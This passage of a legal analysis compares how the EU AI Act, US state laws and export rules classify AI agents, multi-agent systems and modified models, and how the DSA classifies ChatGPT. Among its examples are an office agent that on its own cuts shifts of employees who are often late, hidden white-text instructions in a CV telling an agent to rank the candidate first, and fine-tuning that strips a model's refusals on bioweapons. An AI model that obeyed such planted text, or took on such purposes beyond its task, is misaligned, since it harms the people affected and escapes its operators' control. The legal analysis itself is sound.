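Intended purpose is a bigger problem for agents than either definition. It largely determines whether a system is high-risk, but many agents have no specific purpose, and their vendors advertise them as able to do almost any task on a computer.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a broadly marketed agent, like a general chatbot, as intended for any high-risk use that its vendor does not consistently exclude. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent can do more than a chatbot, so more high-risk uses are feasible. DLA Piper considers this approach effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may be hard to overcome.

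If a vendor advertises an office agent that can "take any task off your team's hands" and bans recruitment only in its terms of service, the draft would still treat the vendor as the provider of a high-risk system. The same would apply to marking exams and assessing loan applications, which the agent could also do. Few vendors would want to assess an agent for all these uses, so most will probably exclude them in every document. Any customer that uses the agent for recruitment will then become its provider under Article 25.

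The draft's use of foreseeability is slightly awkward. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the draft does not change this. But a foreseeable use can also fall within the intended purpose if the vendor has not excluded it. For example, an agent's ranking of job applicants is an intended use if the vendor's documents don't mention it, and misuse if they rule it out. The two rules are consistent, but they make the classification depend on the vendor's documents, which are a better guide to what people will do with a tool than to what an agent will do by itself.

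The European Commission has apparently not adopted the final guidelines. It still presents the text of 19 May as a draft, so vendors do not yet know whether the final version will keep the rule on general-purpose systems. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026.

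### Purposes that nobody chose

Schnurr describes a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning, reasoning and external tool use. Once a company connects it to internal software, the system may independently do things that contribute to a high-risk purpose, even though nobody deployed it for one. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c), under which a party that changes a system's purpose becomes its provider, is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

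Suppose the supermarket chain gives an office agent access to its email, staff rotas and personnel files, and the manager of its Lyon store asks the agent to cut overtime by 10%. The agent reads the attendance records and gives fewer shifts to employees who are often late. Annex III includes allocating tasks to workers on the basis of their individual behaviour, so a system intended for this would be high-risk. But the manager asked only for less overtime, and the IT department connected the personnel files so that staff could look up phone numbers.

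Under the draft guidelines, the vendor would be responsible if it had not excluded such uses. But if it has carefully excluded them, it did not intend the use, and nobody at the chain decided to change the agent's purpose. The agent cannot be the provider, because only people and organisations can. An employee could therefore lose shifts because of a system that does a high-risk job but has no provider responsible for it as a high-risk system.

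One solution is to hold the chain responsible for giving the agent both a goal and access to data. A company that asks an agent to cut staff costs and lets it read personnel files can expect it to evaluate staff. This might be too strict for the manager's first request, since the chain would become a provider without knowing it. The argument is much stronger once the chain has seen the new rota and lets the agent continue, because the chain is then deciding what the agent is for.

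The vendor could also prevent the problem technically. Nannini and colleagues discuss *privilege minimisation* outside the model, where separate software limits what an agent can reach, whatever the model requests. A vendor that excludes employment uses could block personnel files by default, although this would also stop harmless tasks, such as looking up a phone number. The draft guidelines require only that the vendor describe its limits clearly and coherently. The final version could add that an exclusion carries little weight if the agent can ignore it.

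**Gradual change** causes a similar problem in agents that are high-risk from the start. Suppose a recruiting agent keeps notes on which candidates its users reject. After several months, the notes record that recruiters dislike employment gaps, and the agent begins to rank parents returning to work lower. Nobody has changed the weights or the code. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the definition of substantial modification treats changes as separate events, while an agent like this adapts continuously.

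Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, but a provider can often make drift traceable. It can do this by logging every note, testing the agent regularly on the same 500 fictional applications, and restoring an earlier version of its memory if the rankings shift too far. If the provider's first assessment sets limits on how far the rankings may shift, it can also argue that changes within those limits are not substantial modifications. If a provider can do none of this, its agent should probably not rank job applicants.

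### Several agents, one system

Many products divide a task among several agents. The software firm from the recruiting example could replace its assistant with four agents: one that turns CVs into a table, one that verifies qualifications, one that ranks candidates, and one that books interviews. The firm might argue that only the one that ranks candidates is high-risk, because the Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

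The draft guidelines rule this argument out by treating the four agents as a single system, because their joint outputs influence a decision about an individual. A component's own exemption does not apply if the system as a whole influences key aspects of the decision. The European Commission expressly extends this to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

This is sensible, because a mistake by a minor component can decide the outcome. If the CV reader fails to record foreign degrees on 20 of 1,000 CVs, those 20 applicants may lose their chance before scoring begins. A component can still be exempt if it is separable and does not feed or structure outputs that influence the decision. The scheduler would qualify if it only booked interviews for candidates a recruiter had already chosen, but not if it also dropped everyone who failed to reply within an hour.

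The single-system rule settles only the classification. It does not determine who the provider of the combination is, which is easy to answer in some cases and very hard in others:

| Configuration | One system? | Provider of the combination | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four recruiting agents from the software firm | Yes | The firm | The supermarket chain |
| The firm's agent always consults another company's background-check agent | Yes | The firm | The chain |
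| The chain links two vendors' agents itself to screen applicants | Yes | Probably the chain | The chain |
| The firm's agent finds an outside agent while it is working | Unclear | Probably the firm, if it allowed this | The chain |
| The firm's agent creates its own sub-agents | Yes | The firm | The chain |

### Agents from different companies

Agents from different companies can work together through shared protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which specify how programs exchange requests and results. Publishing a protocol does not make Google or Anthropic the provider of every system that uses it.

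When the software firm designs its agent to consult a particular background-check agent, the firm is the provider of the combined system, and the background-check company supplies a component. Article 25(4) then requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access. The background-check company may also be a provider in its own right. If it markets its agent for screening job applicants, that agent is probably high-risk by itself.

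If the chain buys two agents separately and connects them, it resembles the hospital with four medical systems. Its position is clearer, though, because it has built a system for selecting applicants and put it into service for its own use, which fits the ordinary definition of a provider. An IT employee could connect the agents in an afternoon by changing a few settings, without realising that the chain now needs a conformity assessment for the combined system.

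The hardest case is an agent that chooses its partners while working. Suppose the firm's agent cannot verify a Portuguese diploma, so it searches a public directory and sends the question to an agent run by a company in Lisbon. The draft guidelines refer to components configured for a high-risk use, but nobody configured these two agents to work together. The Lisbon company may not know that its answer will affect a job application. Holding the firm responsible seems best, because it chose to let its agent look for outside help. But the answer could arrive within two seconds, too soon for the firm to sign a written agreement with the company. To comply with Article 25(4), the firm would have to restrict its agent to partners with which it already has agreements.

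Nugteren accepts that the single-system rule stops companies from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting up their products, but argues that it misses collective risks among agents under separate control. These agents may not share any high-risk purpose. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no program had malfunctioned. Nugteren would leave some of these risks, such as price collusion between agents, to competition law.

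Nugteren's main experimental evidence is less convincing. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, and the pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Nugteren presents this as a failure that emerged solely from interaction, but the experiment concerns somebody who deliberately splits a harmful task between two models, not two agents that cause harm by accident. It shows that testing each model separately can miss a danger, but not how often ordinary agents cause harm together.

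Finding the agent at fault can also be difficult. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them. The experts had full logs, but a company in a real incident usually sees only its own.

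Reporting rules divide the evidence further, because providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. The Omnibus has brought more of the supervision together where one company makes both the model and the agent, but it does not help when three companies are involved and each reports only its own part. Nugteren proposes joint investigations and verifiable identifiers for agents, so that investigators can at least establish which agents took part.

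**Transparency duties** work better for one agent than for several. Nugteren reports that draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 define interaction with a person to include exchanging actions as well as content. If a provider cannot tell whether its agent will deal with people or other software, the guidelines require the agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever contact with a person is likely. Nugteren would also require disclosure when several agents contribute to one output. That would help an investigator more than a rejected applicant, who needs to know the reason for the decision and whom to complain to.

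### Sub-agents created at run time

A main agent can divide a large task by creating temporary sub-agents. It gives each one instructions and tools, collects its results and then shuts it down. To read 1,000 CVs, the main agent might create 50 sub-agents and give each one 20 CVs.

The 50 sub-agents are better seen as parts of the main agent's system than as new AI systems, each with its own documentation and registration. Nobody supplies them separately, and they may exist for only a few minutes. The single-system rule leads to the same result. The software firm remains the provider and the chain remains the deployer, even if some of the sub-agents run on another company's model. That company is responsible for the model under the separate rules for general-purpose models.

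The firm still has to assess components that do not yet exist. One sub-agent might be told to mark applicants down heavily for a gap in employment and another to ignore it, so identical applicants could get different scores. The firm cannot test every set of instructions in advance, but it can limit them, for example by forbidding sub-agents any tool that the main agent lacks, and it can run the same CV many times to measure how much the scores vary. Creating sub-agents within those limits is part of the assessed system's normal operation and should not count as a substantial modification.

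The answer changes if the agent builds a program that stays in use. Suppose the chain asks a general coding agent to write a program that screens applicants, then uses that program for its own vacancies. The chain is the provider because it has had an AI system developed and put it into service, just as if it had hired a contractor. The coding agent's vendor is not the program's provider, just as the maker of a text editor is not the provider of programs written with it.

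### Guidance or new rules

Most of the critics accept that the Act applies to agents. They disagree about how much that achieves.

Nannini and colleagues are the most comfortable with the existing definitions. They think legislators deliberately left out a legal category for agents because they wanted a definition that would not need updating with every new design. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the recruiting agent, the inventory would show that it reads CVs, writes to a calendar and sends rejections, and that each of these affects applicants. This is good practical advice, but it works less well for an agent that can use any website, because its possible actions are almost unlimited.

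*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents a report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Staes-Polet describes agents as general-purpose models with added *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and act. The Act regulates both the models and the systems built on them, and the report assigns safety measures to each of the companies involved. According to Nugteren, The Future Society also argues that the new risks from agents may justify updating Annex III.

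Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work at the same organisation, are more critical of how the Act works in practice. The high-risk rules require accuracy, but an agent that distributes housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer to compare its decisions with. The rules also require that a person be able to stop the system, but stopping an agent does not retrieve an email it has sent or reverse a payment it has made. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that explicitly cover agents, and guidance from the AI Office on what model providers must do about them.

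One of their objections seems overstated. They argue that the Act's list of attacks does not cover hidden instructions, such as white text in a CV that tells an agent to rank the candidate first. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model produce a mistake, which describes the white text fairly well. A standard could explain how to test for such attacks without any change to the law.

Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian institute Mila who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, goes further than either group. Most of the nine recommendations in Nugteren's brief concern testing, documentation and incident investigation, but the first is that the Commission consider adding agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability to Annex III. Nugteren cites Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo, whose version, the "Risk Jump", would automatically classify a sufficiently autonomous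 system as high-risk, whatever its field. This would address the main weakness of the present rules, under which an agent with access to a company's servers or bank account may be subject to almost no requirements.

Nugteren would consider how proactive an agent is and how sensitive its tools are, rather than use a simple cut-off. An agent that searches the web when asked would score low on both, while one that can decide to move money without being asked would score high. The distinction is sensible, but most agents fall somewhere in between. The same product can also move from one end to the other when a customer connects a new tool, so the question of who changed the system would come up constantly.

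Nugteren suggests that the Commission use its power under Article 7 to amend Annex III, but Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas. The Commission could add a type of agent used in recruitment or education. A threshold that applied in every field, such as the Risk Jump, would need new legislation from the Parliament and the Council.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose another focus for regulation, the *orchestration layer*, which is the software that coordinates agents and connects them to other systems. This would place responsibility with those who can limit permissions, keep logs and stop a task. It works best when one company runs the orchestration. When two companies' agents deal with each other directly, each company has its own layer and neither company sees the whole exchange.

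Relying on guidance makes most sense where the Act already imposes duties but it is unclear who has them. The Commission could use its planned guidelines on Article 25 to specify who the provider is when a customer connects two agents, or when an agent takes on a high-risk task by itself. A legal definition of "agent" would not settle who the provider is in either case.

Guidance cannot make a coding agent high-risk, however, because programming is not in Annex III. If legislators want providers to assess such agents before release, they will have to change the law. They would also need suitable technical standards first. Otherwise, they would be extending the current requirements on accuracy and human oversight to the agents that fit them worst.

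## Definitions of models and derivatives outside the EU

The EU regulates both models and systems, so one recruiting agent can involve both a model provider and a system provider. Laws elsewhere usually cover only one of the two. California and New York regulate companies that train the largest models, while Colorado regulates software that influences important decisions about people. China and the United States also define models in their export rules. A company that changes somebody else's model can therefore have duties in one place and none in another.

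Four cases help to compare these texts. All four use the same base model, an open-weight language model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk.

- **Light fine-tune:** The software firm uses 10^22 FLOP to train the base model further on CVs, and sells the result as a recruiting assistant.
- **Distilled model:** Another company trains a small student on the base model's answers. This takes 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, including the computation to generate the answers.
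- **Merge:** Somebody averages two separately trained models, each of which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and offers the result to customers.
- **Agent:** The software firm connects an unmodified copy of the base model to email and a calendar, so that it can rank applicants and book interviews.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model, which is much like the EU's general-purpose model, is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

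California's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes it a frontier model. The Act does not mention synthetic data, so if the developer had instead used the 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private training text, California's count might not include that compute, although the EU's would.

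The duties fall on a *frontier developer*, a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power. In the case of the light fine-tune, the recruiting model is a frontier model because the original run counts towards its total, but the software firm is not a frontier developer because it used only 10^22 FLOP.

Larger modifications are harder to classify. Suppose a company adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP to somebody else's open model, which also took 6 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much, so on a literal reading there is a frontier model without a frontier developer. The literal reading is still better. If the second company were treated as having "used" the computation in the original run, anyone who lightly fine-tuned a frontier model would become a frontier developer,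 and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Probably very few models, if any, fall into this gap for now. Rough figures for Cursor's Composer 2.5 put its total at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

The merged model may fall into the same gap. The Act refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, so it is unclear whether both parent models count. Either way, the person who merged them used almost no computation and has no duties.

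The student model is far below the threshold, however large its teacher was. The legislature knew it was leaving such models out. It found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require more legislation.

SB 53 defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly how the EU defines an AI *system*. The whole recruiting agent could therefore be a "model" in California, but this has little legal consequence because the software firm has not trained it.

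Agents are more relevant to the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. If the model acts in combination with other software, the harm counts only if the model materially contributed to it.

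**Large developers and modified models.** A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. But every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

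The Act does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides. The EU has gone more than two years without producing guidelines on its own version of this question, so having companies answer it publicly has some merit. The risk is that a developer sets the threshold too high.

A developer "deploys" a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under this definition, a private preview for outside testers is not a deployment. A public test arena is harder to classify, because the developer wants an evaluation but the visitors may only want answers.

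By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the open questions of implementation. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis.

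### The vetoed bill that named derivatives

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modified models much more directly. It had a category of *covered model derivatives*, and none of the later texts has anything quite like it.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with less fine-tuning than that, copies changed after training in other ways, and copies combined with other software.

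The bill would have counted both the light fine-tune and the agent as derivatives, and required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model and those derivatives from causing critical harm. Someone would always have been responsible, but a developer that publishes its weights has little control over what others do with them.

California's fine-tuning threshold was a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, while the EU's one-third test scales with the compute used to train the original model. The two are close for a base model trained with 10^26 operations, where California's threshold equals 30% of the original compute. For a base model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been only 3%, while a third would be about 3.3 × 10^26. More and more modifiers would have crossed California's threshold as base models grew.

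The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Merging uses no new data, so a merge with a covered parent would have been a derivative under the clause on other changes. In the test case neither parent is covered, so the bill would not have covered the merge. It also would not have covered a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that somebody else fine-tuned with another 5 × 10^25, although SB 53 would now count the total of 1.4 × 10^26.

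Pistillo and Villalobos think the derivative clauses could have included distilled models. That seems doubtful for a student model trained from scratch, because every kind of derivative the clauses listed was a copy of a covered model. A student made by removing parts of its teacher would fit the clauses better.

They also propose a different line for fine-tuning, at 15% of the original training compute. It comes from a published scaling law, under which a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%:

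0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This means 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%. By the same formula, using one third more compute, the EU's threshold, would reduce the loss by about 4%. These figures indicate when an improvement is large enough to detect, not when a model becomes dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore modifications below 15% because regulators cannot track so many small ones. SB 53 counts all fine-tuning, but solves this problem by placing duties only on those who used a huge amount of compute themselves.

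### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) briefly covered distillation by name. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the act's original two-part definition of a frontier model. The first part covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model that was distilled from one of these at a cost above $5 million and had similar capabilities to it.

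Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment to New York's law removed the distillation clause and the dollar threshold, bringing the definition into line with California's. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

The change to New York's Act made less difference than one might expect. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for training a model with 10^26 FLOP. At that price, $5 million would pay for 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student in the test case would have cost about $250,000, well below $5 million, so the original Act would not have covered it either.

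The original Act might also have imposed no duties on the developer of a more expensive student model, because it applied only to large developers. According to Cooley, a company had to have spent over $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model. An outsider that spent $6 million distilling one model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

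The clause would have mattered most for a laboratory that trained a very large teacher model, kept it private and sold only the distilled student. Under the California-style definition, the laboratory is a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model, so releasing it does not by itself require a transparency report.

The amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up that spends $1 billion on training and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the old test, but under the new one it would be an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

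### Colorado

Colorado's definitions contain no compute threshold. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person, for example in hiring, lending or housing. The technology must process personal data and compute an output, but it does not have to infer or learn anything. A hand-written points formula for CVs therefore qualifies if its scores affect who gets the job. So does logistic regression, whose status in the EU is doubtful. The bill exempts calculators, databases and spreadsheets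 that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

A *developer* makes or sells such a tool, or builds a component meant for one, and a *deployer* uses the tool. In the light fine-tune and agent cases, the software firm is a developer because it sells a tool for ranking applicants, and the supermarket chain would be the deployer if it did business in Colorado. These roles would be the same if the tool's model were distilled or merged.

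The base model's developer is probably not a developer under Colorado's definition. A component counts only if it was designed, marketed or contracted for use in this kind of tool, and its maker is exempt if it had no actual knowledge of the integration. That exemption would also help a company if another firm's recruiting agent found the company's agent in a public directory.

Colorado defines "substantial modification" more narrowly than the EU, as a deliberate change that materially alters the tool's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted *use*. Replacing the underlying model is not a substantial modification if the tool still does the same job, but it may be a "material update", which the developer must tell deployers about if it is likely to affect the tool's performance. The EU uses one term for both kinds of change.

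A retailer that buys a hiring tool and adapts it to choose employees for promotion very likely becomes the tool's provider in the EU. In Colorado, the modified tool seems to have no developer. A company that modifies a tool becomes a developer there if its change turns an uncovered tool into a covered one, but this tool was already covered. The retailer could also rely on an exclusion for companies that develop a tool only for internal purposes. The original vendor stops being the developer because an unaffiliated company has changed the tool's use.

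This is less serious than it would be in the EU, because developers in Colorado mainly have to provide documentation and notices. The retailer is still a deployer, so it must tell employees about the tool in advance, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

Colorado's law deals better with agents that take on a purpose nobody chose. Suppose the office agent that cut overtime by giving unpunctual employees fewer shifts had done so at a chain's shop in Denver. The law excludes routine scheduling unless it materially influences pay, so the chain is probably a deployer, whatever it meant the agent to do. But the chain must give notice before the use, which it cannot do if it does not know about the use.

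General chatbots are outside the law if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using them that way. A recruiter who configures one to rank CVs would probably lose this exclusion.

The Attorney General is still writing rules that will partly determine how much influence is "material". In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objects to a presumption of material influence in the October draft and asks for the narrower standard in the statute. The statute expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions, so the dispute is over how broad this one is.

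California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but cover fewer tools, because a tool must substantially replace human decision-making to be covered (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a manager understands the agent's ranking, reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it, California's rules don't apply to the agent. Colorado's rules still do if the ranking affects who gets the job.

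### Export controls

An export rule has to define what crosses the border, and for AI this can be the weights, the know-how or only the answers.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt. If a company further trained an open model and kept the new weights private, the rule would have covered them only if the further training was substantial, so the software firm could have exported its light fine-tune without a licence. This makes sense because a foreign company could download the base model and repeat the fine-tuning cheaply. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

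China's proposed export controls rely much less on computation. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. Exporting the restricted technologies would require a licence, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the list is still a draft, but some transfers have required advance registration since the day it was published.

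The prohibited items include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Unlike the EU, China would make certain agents a separate legal category. The category depends on what the agent serves, so it would not include the recruiting agent. A fine-tune that used very little compute could also be a prohibited export if its data were sensitive enough.

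China's draft AI export rules cover deploying a model that contains restricted technology abroad, but not providing access to it through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. A merge of two published Chinese models would probably be exempt. The status of a private fine-tune of a published model is less clear, because the original weights are public but the changes to them are not.

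A foreign company would need a licence to obtain a copy of a restricted model, but the API exclusion apparently lets it distil the model without one, by buying the model's answers and training a student model on them. American laboratories complain that Chinese companies copy their models this way.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, divides AI businesses into those that develop and provide AI and those that use another company's AI to offer a product or service. The firm with the recruiting agent fits the second group well, because it did not change the model. The firm that lightly fine-tuned a model could belong to either group, since the definitions set no threshold for how much further training makes a business a developer. The companies that made the student and merged models look like developers if they supply those models to others.

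The Act treats a customer that only receives an AI product as a user, so the supermarket chain would not be an AI business, even though it decides whom to interview. In the EU and Colorado, it would be a deployer with its own duties.

### Where the texts disagree

| Text and its status in December 2026 | Light fine-tune | Distilled model | Merge | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier model, but the firm is not a frontier developer | Not a frontier model | Possibly a frontier model, but without a frontier developer | No new frontier developer |
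| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Derivative | Probably outside | Outside, as neither parent is covered | Derivative |
| New York RAISE Act, original version (amended) | No duties for the firm | Outside, as it cost under $5 million | No duties for the person merging | No duties for the firm |
| New York RAISE Act, amended version (from January 2027) | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 |
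| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Firm is a developer | Depends on use | Depends on use | Firm is a developer |
| US rule on model weights (rescinded) | Not controlled | Not controlled | Probably not controlled | Not controlled |
| China's export list (draft) | Depends on the technology and data | Depends on the technology and data | Probably exempt if the parents are public | Depends on the technology if deployed abroad; API access excluded |
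| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Firm is an AI business, but of uncertain type | Developer | Developer | Firm offers a product using AI |

The laws differ mostly because they are meant to prevent different harms. California's is meant to prevent catastrophes, and training a model on CVs doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Colorado's is meant to protect people who could lose a job or a loan because of a computer's output, so the amount of computation that went into the model doesn't matter. The two laws can therefore classify the light fine-tune in opposite ways without either being mistaken.

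The results are harder to defend if the software firm instead uses the same 10^22 FLOP to remove the base model's refusals to help with biological weapons, then publishes the modified model. Colorado's law does not apply, because nobody is making a decision about a job or a loan. The firm has no duties under SB 53 either, although this is the kind of danger the Act addresses. The base model's developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, but it is unclear whether another firm's modified copy is still "its" model. SB 1047 would have treated the copy as a derivative and required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent the harm.

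A distilled student model is too small to meet any of the compute thresholds. New York's original clause was the only one written for distillation, but its cost threshold would also have excluded the student. The laws in Colorado and South Korea can still cover the company that sells the student, because their definitions depend on what a business offers, not on how it trained the model.

Companies also have to be careful with words that several laws share. If the software firm replaces the model in its recruiting assistant with a much more accurate one, the change is probably a substantial modification in the EU unless the firm planned for it. In Colorado it is a material update, and the firm only has to notify its customers. California's SB 53 places no duty on the firm, but the new model's developer may have to publish a transparency report, depending on whether it considers the model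 "substantially modified".

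## Disputes over which legal category a product belongs to

Courts and regulators also have to fit AI products into laws written for other things, such as search engines, computer hacking and defective goods. In 2025 and 2026, two American courts and the European Commission had to decide which of these older categories suited a chatbot, a shopping agent and a companion app.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

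The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates *intermediary services*, which handle information for other people. Some only transmit it (mere conduit), some keep temporary copies to speed up transmission (caching), and some store it at a user's request (hosting). An *online platform*, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads its users' content to the public. An *online search engine* lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points out that the DSA doesn't assign search engines to any of the three groups.

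ChatGPT writes answers from what its model learned in training, and for some questions it also searches the web. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

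OpenAI does not seem to have resisted the search engine label. Its DSA transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI has been more careful about how much of ChatGPT the label covers. A spokesperson confirmed, in a report carried by PYMNTS, that OpenAI's published EU user figures count only the search function.

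The main objections came from outside OpenAI. In Jahangir (2025), *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata said that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that regulators should distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers. The second point is hard to reconcile with the legislation. The DSA accepts results in any format, and recital 119 of the AI Act describes providing a search engine through a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. Barata's first point is stronger, because a request for a birthday poem involves no search.

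Lorente and Gardhouse would go further than the Commission and treat ChatGPT as a search engine even when it does not search. They argue that the knowledge stored in a model trained on much of the internet works like a search engine's index. This stretches the definition too far, because a model without web access cannot search any website. Their argument would also make almost every large language model a search engine, including one running offline on a laptop.

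They also see ChatGPT as partly a platform, because it stores users' prompts and lets people create custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions). This classification is more plausible for custom GPTs shared with the public than for private conversations. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use the shared GPTs, so it is unclear whether that part of the service would reach the threshold for the strictest rules.

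Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability, since platform law generally protects companies from liability for content their users uploaded. This probably overstates the label's effect, because the DSA's protection for hosting covers information that a user provided, and OpenAI would still have had to show that somebody else had provided ChatGPT's answers. The Commission also had a simpler reason not to use the label, which is that most ChatGPT conversations do not spread content to the public. It classified Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day because their users do.

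The designation will require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, minors and users' mental health. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits, publish a database of its advertisements and give vetted researchers access to data. These duties start in January 2027, but the DSA's general rules for search engines already apply. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

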